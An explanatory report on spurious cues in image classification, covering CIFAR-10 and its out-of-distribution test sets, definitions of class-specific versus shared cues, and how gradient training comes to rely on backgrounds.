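# Class-specific and shared spurious cues in image classification, and the errors they cause on out-of-distribution test sets

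## Image classifiers, spurious cues and the test sets built to match CIFAR-10

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "horse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers fit to a large number of labelled pictures. The fitted network relies on whatever in those pictures helped to predict the labels. The hull of a ship helps, and so does the water around it. Water is a spurious cue for "ship" because it is correlated with the label in the training pictures but is not part of what the label means. A classifier that depends on spurious cues can score well on pictures gathered in the same way as its training pictures but make many more mistakes on pictures gathered differently.

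In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) proposed that spurious cues take two main forms, those that point to a single class and those that occur in several, and that the two forms are associated with different errors. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small colour photographs, and with three test sets that other groups had built to resemble it.

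### From pixels to probabilities

A CIFAR-10 picture is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so the input to the network is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be positive or negative and of any size, and a higher logit counts in favour of its class.

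The softmax function turns the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into ten probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{z_k}}$$

Each $p_j$ lies between 0 and 1, and all ten add up to 1. Suppose the logit for "ship" is 4, the logit for "plane" is 3 and the other eight are 0. Softmax then gives 0.66 to ship, 0.24 to plane and about 0.01 to each of the rest, and the classifier's answer is "ship". Although these values are called probabilities, the formula does not guarantee that answers with a probability of 0.66 are right 66 percent of the time.

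At the start the weights are random and so are the answers. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time and over many passes through the training pictures, so as to lower an average penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pictures, $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its recorded label, and $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability the network gives that label. A picture adds almost nothing to the sum when this probability is close to 1, but it adds 0.42 when the probability is 0.66 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. After training, researchers usually report accuracy, a simpler figure, which is the share of test pictures whose recorded label is the class the network rates most probable.

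### A cow on a beach

The loss depends on pictures only through the probabilities, and it contains no term for the reason behind a correct answer. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates the consequence with three pictures of cows tagged by the commercial service Clarifai. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, the five highest tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of them an animal. The third picture, also of cows by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". Three chosen photographs can't show how often such failures occur, but they do show a classifier missing cows that are in plain view when only the surroundings are unusual.

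Minimising the average loss can lead a network to rely on a spurious cue. Suppose a training set has 500 cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A network that uses only the colour of the ground, and gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually stands on it, classifies 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly. Its average loss is about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives 0.5 to both animals. The ground colour therefore provides most of the reduction in loss that training can achieve, and the shape of the animals can only reduce what remains. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, ground colour alone could bring the loss close to zero, and the network would not need to use the animals at all.

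Şimşek and colleagues point out that even an algorithm that learned the correlation between pictures and labels perfectly could not learn whether that correlation is related to the label's meaning. This limit comes from the labels, so better optimisation does not remove it.

Beery and colleagues also measured the effect of new surroundings, using camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Pictures from one location all have much the same background, and no photographer has composed the scene. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network on ten of the locations. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs from the web. It misclassified 19 percent of animal pictures taken on other days at the training locations and 41 percent of those from nine new locations, although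 the region and the species were the same.

They then cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background. Errors fell to 8 percent at the familiar locations and 20 percent at the new ones. The background had at least made the task harder, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Some background remains inside the box, and lighting and camera angle also differ between locations. A drop in accuracy under new conditions therefore does not by itself prove that a spurious background caused it, and the same caution applies to CIFAR-10.

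### Spurious cues and core features

In this report, a cue is any property of an image that a classifier can use to predict the label. A core feature is a cue that is part of what the label means, such as the wings and tail of a plane or the legs and antlers of a deer. A spurious cue correlates with the label in the training images but is not part of what the label means. Backgrounds are the usual example, but an object's colour, a texture, or the lack of colour in a black-and-white photograph can also be spurious cues.

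People use their knowledge of the world to distinguish spurious cues from genuine ones. The training set contains only pixels and labels, and in it a blue background may predict "plane" about as well as wings do. A spurious cue is not always harmful. Şimşek and colleagues found that most plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set show the wings and tail clearly and also have a blue background, so both cues indicate the correct class. Errors can arise when the cues indicate different classes, as with a plane over the sea.

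An ordinary test set is therefore poorly suited to finding spurious cues. Researchers usually make one by setting aside some of the pictures they have collected, so it contains the same patterns as the training set, such as planes in blue skies and ships on water. A network that relies on the sky to recognize planes can still classify these test pictures correctly. Measuring how much of its accuracy depends on such patterns requires pictures of the same kinds of objects from a somewhat different source.

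### What "out-of-distribution" means here

Statisticians describe a data set as a sample from a distribution, which consists of all the images a collection method could have produced and how likely each one was. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call the training set's distribution "in-distribution" (ID) and estimate ID accuracy on held-out images from it. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set from a different distribution with the same labels.

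In the work on CIFAR-10 and its successors, an out-of-distribution (OOD) image is a new picture of one of the same ten classes, and researchers measure how often the network classifies such images correctly. Another line of research uses the same term for images of unknown classes. For example, a network trained only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes might be shown a giraffe, and the task is to detect that the image belongs to none of them.

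The difference between the distributions can also be very slight. Two of the three OOD sets were meant to have the same distribution as CIFAR-10. The images in all three have no added noise and were not designed to fool a network.

### How the four test sets came about

All but one of the sets derive from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its makers typed some 75,000 English nouns into internet search engines and kept roughly 1,000 to 2,500 results for each. Many of the pictures have little or nothing to do with their keyword.

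CIFAR-10, published in 2009, is a cleaned sample of Tiny Images. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The researchers listed keywords for each class and paid students to pick out the images that actually showed the class, following written instructions. They then checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, both split evenly across the classes.

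By 2018 hundreds of researchers had used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to choose between designs, which might have inflated the reported accuracies. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, therefore repeated the original procedure to collect new test images, now known as CIFAR-10.1. They recovered the keyword for each CIFAR-10 image from its exact copy in Tiny Images. They then kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, and these 250 keywords account for more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10.

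The mix of keywords affects which images a test set contains. In the airplane class, the most common keyword is "stealth_bomber" and the third most common is "stealth_fighter", so a new test set with the ordinary proportion of airliners would have contained quite different planes.

Two authors then took the original roles. One, acting as the students, looked through the CIFAR-10 images for each keyword and picked similar ones from the unused pictures in Tiny Images, collecting about 9,000 candidates. The other, acting as the researchers, removed any that seemed unclear or contrary to the instructions. They drew a random sample from the rest, with the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10, and removed every near-duplicate of a CIFAR-10 image. They ran no classifier on the pictures until the set was complete, so their choices could not depend on which images networks misclassified. They kept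 the set to about 2,000 images (its two versions have 2,021 and 2,000) because a larger one would have required more doubtful pictures for some keywords.

In 2020, Shangyun Lu, Bradley Nott and colleagues made CIFAR-10.2, a second dataset built to match CIFAR-10. Its test set has 2,000 images. Like CIFAR-10.1, it draws on Tiny Images, but different annotators selected the images. It is useful mostly for that reason, because if only CIFAR-10.1 gave lower accuracies, the preferences of the two people who chose its images might be the cause.

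Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) introduced CINIC-10 in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* as a larger and harder replacement for CIFAR-10. They matched groups of ImageNet categories to the ten CIFAR-10 classes, shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and took 21,000 at random for each class, because the smallest class, trucks, had only 21,939. They added all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images to these 210,000 and divided the total into three equal parts for training, validation and testing. The ImageNet pictures are noisier than those of CIFAR-10, and the object is not always centred or cropped. Some pictures do not clearly belong to their class, such as the cows and goats that Darlow and colleagues noticed among the deer.

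Of the 90,000 images in the CINIC-10 test split, 70,000 come from ImageNet, 10,000 are the complete CIFAR-10 test set, and 10,000 are CIFAR-10 *training* images. This does not matter for models trained on CINIC-10's own training split, since its three splits share no CIFAR-10 images. But when a model is trained on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 is used as an OOD test, a ninth of the test images come from the model's training set and another ninth are in-distribution. Keeping only the ImageNet images, as Miller and colleagues did, solves the problem. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of OOD test sets and trained models, also gives the size of the CINIC-10 test set as 70,000.

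The table compares the four test sets. The last column gives the accuracies Şimşek and colleagues obtained after 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, averaged over ten training runs from different random starts.

| Test set | Where the pictures come from | Test images | Accuracy in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images, student annotators | 10,000 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Tiny Images, same keywords | 2,021 or 2,000 | 71% |
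| CIFAR-10.2 | Tiny Images, other annotators | 2,000 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | ImageNet, shrunk, plus CIFAR-10 | 90,000, or 70,000 without CIFAR-10 | 57% |

Accuracies on the two test sets that repeat the CIFAR-10 procedure are within two points of each other, which is evidence that neither result is an accident of image selection. The 57 percent accuracy on CINIC-10 needs no correction if it covers only the 70,000 ImageNet pictures. It may instead cover the full split of 90,000, which includes 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. Because the same networks classified all their training images correctly, those 20,000 would supply about 18,300 correct answers, and accuracy on the ImageNet pictures alone would be only about 47 percent.

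These networks were also weak by the standards of the field. Şimşek and colleagues wanted to study the training set as it is, so they trained the networks without data augmentation, the usual practice of flipping, shifting or otherwise altering training images to add variety. Comparable networks trained with augmentation reach well over 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### The drop that raised the question

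In 2018, Recht and colleagues tested 30 models on their new images, and all of them did worse than on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet networks, two widely used designs, fell from about 93 to about 85 percent. The best model, a "Shake-Shake" network trained on pictures with a random square blanked out, fell from 97.1 to 93.0 percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points |
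|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with blanked-out squares | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| AlexNet, without augmentation | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13 |

The best model's error rate more than doubled, from 2.9 to 7.0 percent, and for some models it tripled. Chance does not account for these increases, because with about 2,000 test images the 95 percent confidence interval extends only slightly more than one percentage point to either side.

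The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could predict the new accuracy of a model quite well from the old one by a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.62 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 65.5\%$$

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore associated with about 1.6 extra points on CIFAR-10.1. For a model with 83 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the fitted line gives 69 percent on CIFAR-10.1. The networks in the 2022 study, which were not used to fit the line, scored 71 percent, so their CIFAR-10.1 accuracy was typical for models with their CIFAR-10 accuracy, although that accuracy was low.

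*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment and included a stronger model trained with automatically chosen augmentations. Its accuracy fell from 98.4 percent on the original CIFAR-10 test set to 95.5 percent on the new one. The paper also reports drops of 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set. People did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models, so whatever makes the new images harder for networks does not seem to make them much harder for humans. Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how the annotators had chosen the images, but they could not say which properties of the images were responsible. Spurious cues are one candidate among several.

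### Where the test sets stand now

Miller and colleagues also found this drop when they evaluated 1,060 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, on both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The models' ID accuracy again predicted their lower OOD accuracy almost exactly.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself has little room left for improvement. By 2021, a vision transformer (a newer kind of network) trained on a far larger collection of images had reduced the test error to 0.5 percent. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 accuracies of 95.1, 96.2 and 98.0 percent for three sizes of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures.

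Comparable recent figures for CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10 are scarce, because researchers now use these sets less to compete on accuracy than to run experiments. Yu and colleagues trained 57 networks on CIFAR-10 (19 designs, three random starts each) to compare methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new images without labels. Most of the methods worked on artificially corrupted images but failed on natural changes of the kind discussed here. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 65 CIFAR-10 networks, tested on sets including CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10.

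The best-known accuracies on the derived sets are therefore still those of networks from 2018 and 2019, and even in that short time the best model's drop shrank from 4.1 to 2.9 points. A current model with broad pretraining may well lose less. The networks in the 2022 study of spurious cues lost far more, 12 points on CIFAR-10.1, so there were many more errors to examine.

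## When a cue belongs to one class and when several classes share it

Şimşek and colleagues sort spurious cues by the labels they correlate with. A "class-specific spurious correlation" is an image property that has no connection with the meaning of a class but correlates with that class's label significantly more than with the other labels, as sea does with ships. A "weak spurious correlation" is a property that has no connection with the meaning of any class and correlates with several labels. The main example is a clear white background, which appears in a noticeable share of the car, ship, bird and deer pictures. The term "weak" is slightly misleading, because a white background is easy to see and is weak only as evidence for any single class. The rest of this report uses the terms class-specific cues and shared cues for the two kinds.

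The same paper's introduction describes a class-specific cue more strictly, as correlating with "exactly one other class than the object class". This wording fits a single misleading picture, such as a plane over the sea, where the sea points to one wrong class, "ship", called the rival class. It is too strict as a rule about a whole training set, because some planes and birds also appear over water. The formal definition requires only a significantly higher correlation, without setting a threshold, and allows a class to have several rivals. For example, blue sky behind a bird points to "plane", while mottled brown ground behind it points to "frog".

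### Class probabilities for a cue

Both definitions become easier to compare when one counts training images. Let $n(y,c)$ be the number of training images of class $y$ that have the cue $c$. The probability of the class given the cue is then

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{n(y,c)}{\sum_{k} n(k,c)}$$

A cue is class-specific when most of this probability falls on one class, and shared when several classes have a sizeable part of it. Entropy gives a single number for how evenly the classes divide the probability:

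$$H(c) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid c)\,\ln P(y \mid c)$$

It is 0 when one class has all of the probability. With ten classes it reaches its maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when each has 0.1. (The confusion score of the 2022 study applies the same formula to the predictions of networks, whereas here it describes only the training images.)

The counts in the following table are invented and assume 5,000 training images per class, as in CIFAR-10. The last column gives $e^{H}$, the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy $H$.

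| Background | Invented counts | Class probabilities | Entropy | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 2,700 ships, 150 planes, 150 birds | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Blue sky | 1,800 planes, 900 birds, 300 ships | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| White | 600 cars, 500 ships, 500 birds, 400 deer | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.38 | 4.0 |

For the sea, the sum is $0.90 \times 0.105 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 2.996 = 0.39$. If a network used only the background, its best prediction for a sea background would be "ship", which would be correct for 90 percent of pictures like these. Its best prediction for a white background would be "car", which would be correct for only 30 percent.

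Blue sky appears with planes twice as often as with birds, so it probably meets the 2022 definition of a class-specific cue, even though both classes share it. There is no natural cutoff between class-specific and shared cues, and a different threshold would put a cue like this in the other category.

A background that occurred equally often in all ten classes would have an entropy of 2.30, the top of the scale. It would not be a cue, since knowing the background would leave the probability of each class unchanged at 0.1. White backgrounds in the table still carry information because they rule out six classes.

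### Known proportions in a synthetic data set

The 2022 study does not include counts like these for the backgrounds in CIFAR-10's ten classes, and its examples come from looking at pictures. Exact proportions are available for *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) because its makers chose them. They used a text-to-image model to generate about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds.

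In one version, each of four dog breeds has its own background in 97 percent of its training images, such as a desert for bulldogs and a jungle for dachshunds. The remaining 3 percent of every breed are on a beach. Only bulldogs appear in the desert, so $P(\text{bulldog} \mid \text{desert}) = 1$ and the entropy of the breed given the desert is 0. Given the beach, each breed has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, the maximum for four classes, so the beach provides no information about the breed.

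Other versions have what Lynch and colleagues call many-to-many correlations. Two breeds share two backgrounds in equal proportion, so each breed has a probability of 0.5 given the background, and the entropy is 0.69. In the test pictures the pairs of breeds exchange backgrounds, so each background is now associated with two wrong breeds. A standard network (ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet) scored 66 to 72 percent on the three one-to-one versions and 47 to 73 percent on the three many-to-many versions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With only four classes, a cue that two of them share can evidently still lower accuracy. The figures don't show which kind of correlation is worse, because the researchers chose the easy, medium and hard versions by how well a standard classifier did on them.

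Whether a cue is class-specific or shared depends on the training set and its list of classes. By the paper's listing, dirt in the easy many-to-many version appears only behind bulldogs in one training set and only behind dachshunds in the other, so it is class-specific within each set but shared when the two are combined. The exact pairs depend on the release, since *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the dataset's official code and paper differ on the many-to-many groups. Similarly, water may be class-specific in CIFAR-10, which has one class of ships, and shared in a collection with many kinds of boats and waterfowl.

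### Other meanings of "shared"

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) give a second pair of definitions in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, a search for spurious features in ImageNet. They write $C_k$ for all images that show an object of class $k$ and $S$ for all images that contain a feature $s$. The feature is spurious if a classifier uses it as evidence for class $k$ although it also occurs without the class. They call it *harmful* if it alone is enough to make the classifier predict $k$ when the image contains no object of that class. They distinguish two cases.

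In a "spurious class extension", the classifier predicts class $k$ for all images in $C_k \cup S$, which show class $k$ or contain the spurious feature, instead of only for those in $C_k$. For example, ImageNet classifiers label a picture of a bird feeder with no bird "hummingbird". In a "spurious shared feature", two classes $k$ and $l$ both have the feature, but $k$ has it in more training images. The classifier then associates the feature with $k$ and also predicts $k$ for images in $S \cap C_l$. For example, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers label many fountains with a jet "fireboat".

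In this second case, "shared" means nearly the opposite of what it means for a white background. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 600 fireboat pictures and 200 fountain pictures contain a jet of water. The probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56, below that of the blue sky in the table above. The jet correlates much more with "fireboat" than with "fountain", so under the 2022 definition it is a class-specific cue, and "fireboat" is the rival class for fountains. The jet misleads the classifier because the two classes share it unevenly. Twigs are a better counterpart to the white background because they appear behind many kinds of birds. Neuhaus and colleagues mention this example in passing and add that different classifiers may disagree about what such a picture shows.

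The bird feeder is a class-specific cue. In the training set it appears only in hummingbird pictures, so $P(\text{hummingbird} \mid \text{feeder}) = 1$. But only about 15 percent of the hummingbird pictures show a feeder clearly, and another 15 percent show part of one. So a cue can predict a class with near certainty even though most pictures of that class lack it.

A class extension differs from the CIFAR-10 cases in the kind of picture that exposes it. Every picture in CIFAR-10 and its successors is supposed to show one of the ten classes, so in each error the classifier chooses another of the ten over the true class. A picture of a feeder without a bird has no correct label among the ImageNet classes, and Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ordinary test accuracy can't reveal this problem. The two cases can also overlap. The researchers' classifiers labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird",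 although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers attribute this partly to the feeder's imitation flowers, since real flowers appear with both animals.

Şimşek and colleagues define their two kinds of cue by correlations in the data, while Neuhaus and colleagues also require that a classifier has learned the feature. Under the first definition, sea can be class-specific in the training images even if some network ignores it.

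In a third usage, a spurious feature is shared if it turns up for two classes, regardless of the proportions. Singla and Feizi (2021) use the term this way in *Salient ImageNet*, where paid workers judged whether individual units in a network responded to the object itself or to something else. Their examples include tree branches for the titi (a monkey) and the junco (a bird), and food for "plate" and "ice cream". The formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, also does not depend on the proportions, and it allows one attribute to form a spurious correlation with each of two labels.

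| Original term | Which classes have the cue | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Class-specific spurious correlation (Şimşek and colleagues) | One much more than the others | Class-specific cue |
| Weak spurious correlation (Şimşek and colleagues) | Several, with no clear favourite | Shared cue |
| Spurious class extension (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Mainly one, and the cue alone triggers it | Class-specific cue |
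| Spurious shared feature (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Two, one of them more often | Class-specific cue for the class that has it more often |
| Shared spurious feature (Singla and Feizi) | Two, in any proportion | Either, depending on the proportions |

These probabilities also depend on how one describes the cue. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that a classifier labelled a picture of a red flower "hummingbird", but changed its answer when they changed the flower's colour. It also did not label a backpack in the style of the red flower "hummingbird". The cue is therefore closer to "red and flower-shaped" than to "flower", so counting flowers in the training images would measure the wrong thing. People who inspect images by eye may not describe the cue correctly.

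### Pointed ears and spread wings

Şimşek and colleagues' examples of class-specific spurious correlations include dogs with pointed ears, which their networks classified as cats, and birds with open wings against a blue sky, which the networks classified as planes. These examples fit poorly with the paper's own terms. Ears and wings are parts of animals, and elsewhere the paper counts wings and tails among the features of planes and uses "correlations" only for colours, backgrounds and textures.

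Entropy measures how strongly a cue favours one class, but someone still has to judge whether the cue is part of what the label means. If 4,000 cats and 1,000 dogs in a training set had visible pointed ears (these numbers are also invented), the probability of "cat" given such ears would be 0.8 and the entropy 0.50, close to the value for the sea. A ship's hull would also have a low entropy.

Singla and Feizi found that whether workers judged an attribute core or spurious depended on how the instructions defined "spurious". They first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Pointed ears would be spurious for "cat" by the same definition. Singla and Feizi then asked instead whether the attribute was part of the object, which made limbs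 core.

They also give a formal condition. With $L$ for the label, $C$ for the core features and $S$ for the spurious ones,

$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

The condition means that once the core features are known, the spurious ones add no information about the label. This works well for the sea, which adds nothing when a vessel's hull and deck are in full view. For the ears, the condition is circular. If $C$ includes them, they are core by assumption. If $C$ consists of the muzzle and the body, and these are sufficient, the ears add nothing and count as spurious. Singla and Feizi also call the condition incomplete, but their reason is that other confounding factors may exist.

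Researchers use several standards to decide whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and found that 44 percent judged a correlation by whether it holds on new data, 36 percent by its relevance to the task, 28 percent by the harm it might do and 18 percent by whether a person would use it. Only 4 percent used a causal definition. The same cue can meet some of these standards and fail others. Pointed ears are relevant to recognising a cat, and people use them, but the rule "pointed ears mean cat" fails on a test set with many German shepherds.

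Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer wants from the model and is rarely a property of the data. They object in particular to treating everything outside the object as irrelevant. In one of their examples, an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" shows a person holding up the fish. The angler counts as spurious only because the task allows a single label and "angler" is not one of the classes. This criticism of how the word is generally used is fair, but it applies less to CIFAR-10, whose makers told annotators what each class should contain, so "ship" clearly means the vessel and not the water.

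For CIFAR-10, a workable rule is to count a cue as core if it is part of the meaning of the label it points to. Pointed ears are therefore a core feature of cats and wings a core feature of planes, even when they lead a model to label a dog as a cat or a bird as a plane. A core feature need not be present in every member of the class. *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023) counts any visible part of the object as core, including the third leg that an image generator might give a gymnast.

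Colour and texture are hard to classify as core or spurious. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) lists fur as a core feature of otters, whereas Şimşek and colleagues count an object's texture as a spurious correlation. By the rule just given, a truck's white paint is spurious because trucks can be any colour, but a frog's mottled green and brown could be either.

By this rule, some of the errors that Şimşek and colleagues (2022) attribute to class-specific spurious correlations come from core features that two classes share, and a network that ignored every background would still make them. A picture of a bird with spread wings in a blue sky contains both a core feature of planes, the wings, and a spurious one, the sky. The picture alone doesn't show which of them led the network to answer "plane". To find out, one would have to change the sky and leave the wings as they are.

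## How training makes a network rely on a spurious cue

In the earlier example with 500 cows and 500 camels, ground colour predicted the label for 95 percent of the pictures. The animal's shape predicted it for all of them, so a network that used only shape could have reached a lower loss than one that used only ground colour. The way a network combines its cues and the order in which it learns them help explain why training gives weight to the spurious cue anyway.

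### Logits as sums of evidence

Suppose that some of the inputs to a network's last layer respond to core features and the others to spurious cues. The logit of class $k$ for an image $x$ is then

$$z_k(x) = b_k + \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{core}} w_{kc}\,x_c + \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{spurious}} w_{ks}\,x_s$$

where $x_c$ and $x_s$ measure how strongly each cue appears in the image, the weights $w$ measure how much it counts for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. This is a simplification, because in a real network a single input to the last layer may respond to wings and blue sky together.

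The following table uses invented numbers. Sea adds 3 to the logit for "ship", and a white background adds 2 to the logits for "car", "ship", "bird" and "deer". The core features add 5 to the correct class's logit when the object is clear and 1 when it is faint. All other contributions are 0.

| Image | Logits above 0 | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Clear plane over the sea | plane 5, ship 3 | plane 0.84, ship 0.11 |
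| Faint plane over the sea | ship 3, plane 1 | ship 0.65, plane 0.09 |
| Clear dog on white | dog 5, the four others 2 each | dog 0.81, the four others 0.04 each |
| Faint dog on white | the four others 2 each, dog 1 | the four others 0.20 each, dog 0.07 |

The core feature outweighs either background when the object is clear. If the object is faint, the sea background leads the network to answer "ship", which is wrong, with fairly high confidence. The white background also leads to an error, but it raises four logits by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the white background doesn't change the relative probabilities of those four classes.

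The sizes of these contributions depend on the class probabilities $P(k \mid c)$ in the previous section. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight or logit changes. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the recorded label and $p_k$ otherwise. Its average over all training images with a cue $c$ is the mean predicted probability of class $k$ minus $P(k \mid c)$. A network that used only the background would stop changing when its predicted probabilities equaled $P(k \mid c)$. With the invented counts used before, the logit for "ship" would then exceed the logit for "plane" by $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.9$ on a sea background, while the logit for "car" would exceed the logit for "deer" by only $\ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.4$ on a white background.

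The average gradient is also close to zero if the network puts no weight on the background and predicts every label correctly from core features. So the final loss does not determine how much weight the background gets, which depends on how training proceeds.

### Statistical skew

Networks are usually trained with gradient descent, which adjusts each weight using the gradient of the loss. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied what gradient descent does when the core feature is easy to use and always correct. Earlier explanations had mostly assumed that the core feature was noisy or harder to learn than the spurious one.

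Their simplest model has two inputs. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. The core input always equals $y$. The ground input equals $y$ in a fraction $p$ of the training images and $-y$ in the rest. The classifier computes the score $w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{ground}}x_{\text{ground}}$ and predicts "cow" if the score is positive.

Both weights start at 0, so every image has the same influence on the first update. The core input agrees with the label in every image, while the ground input agrees in a share $p$ and disagrees in a share $1-p$. The first update therefore makes the ground weight $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ times the core weight. With 95 percent agreement, the ground weight is 90 percent of the core weight after this step.

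Nagarajan and colleagues solved the rest of the process exactly for the exponential loss $e^{-y\cdot\text{score}}$, which leads to similar training behaviour to cross-entropy and is easier to analyse. After training time $t$,

$$w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\right]$$

$$w_{\text{ground}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\right]$$

For $p = 0.95$ these formulas give the following weights.

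| Training time $t$ | Core weight | Ground weight | Ground ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The ground weight never decreases. It rises towards a limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.47$, and its ratio to the core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing, more and more slowly. Increasing the training time from a thousand units to a million only halves this ratio, which reaches zero only in the limit of infinite training.

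The ratio also shows when errors occur. The classifier is correct on every training image, including cows on sand, but it can misclassify a cow on sand when the core input is weaker than in training, for example because the animal is partly hidden. At $t = 100$, this happens when the core input falls below 37 percent of its usual strength. A test set with less clear objects can therefore reveal a reliance on backgrounds that the training images did not.

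Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew because it comes from the unequal numbers of images with and without the usual background. They proved a more general version in which the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$. The ratio shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger, and it is zero from the start if $p = 0.5$.

Nagarajan and colleagues also isolated the effect in a neural network. They made ten copies of each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew a different pattern of lines on each copy, with one pattern assigned to each class. The pattern carries no information about the label in these 50,000 images. For a second training set, they added 81 duplicates of every image whose pattern matched its class, which brought the total to 455,000 images. Matching images then outnumbered the others by 82 to 9, slightly less than the 10 to 1 stated in the paper. The duplicates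 contain no new information, but the network trained on the second set depended more on the patterns. The network trained on the balanced set was not completely robust, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

### Simple cues and gradient starvation

The core and spurious inputs are equally easy to use in the two-input model, but usually not in photographs. The average colour of a background is close to a weighted sum of pixels, whereas a wing can appear anywhere and at any angle, so the network needs several layers to recognise it. Gradient descent tends to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, which is called "simplicity bias".

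Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that researchers have no agreed measure of how simple a feature is. Some artificial data sets avoid this problem. In one they used, the task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The spurious cue is the answer to the same question for a shorter string, so it is simpler by construction.

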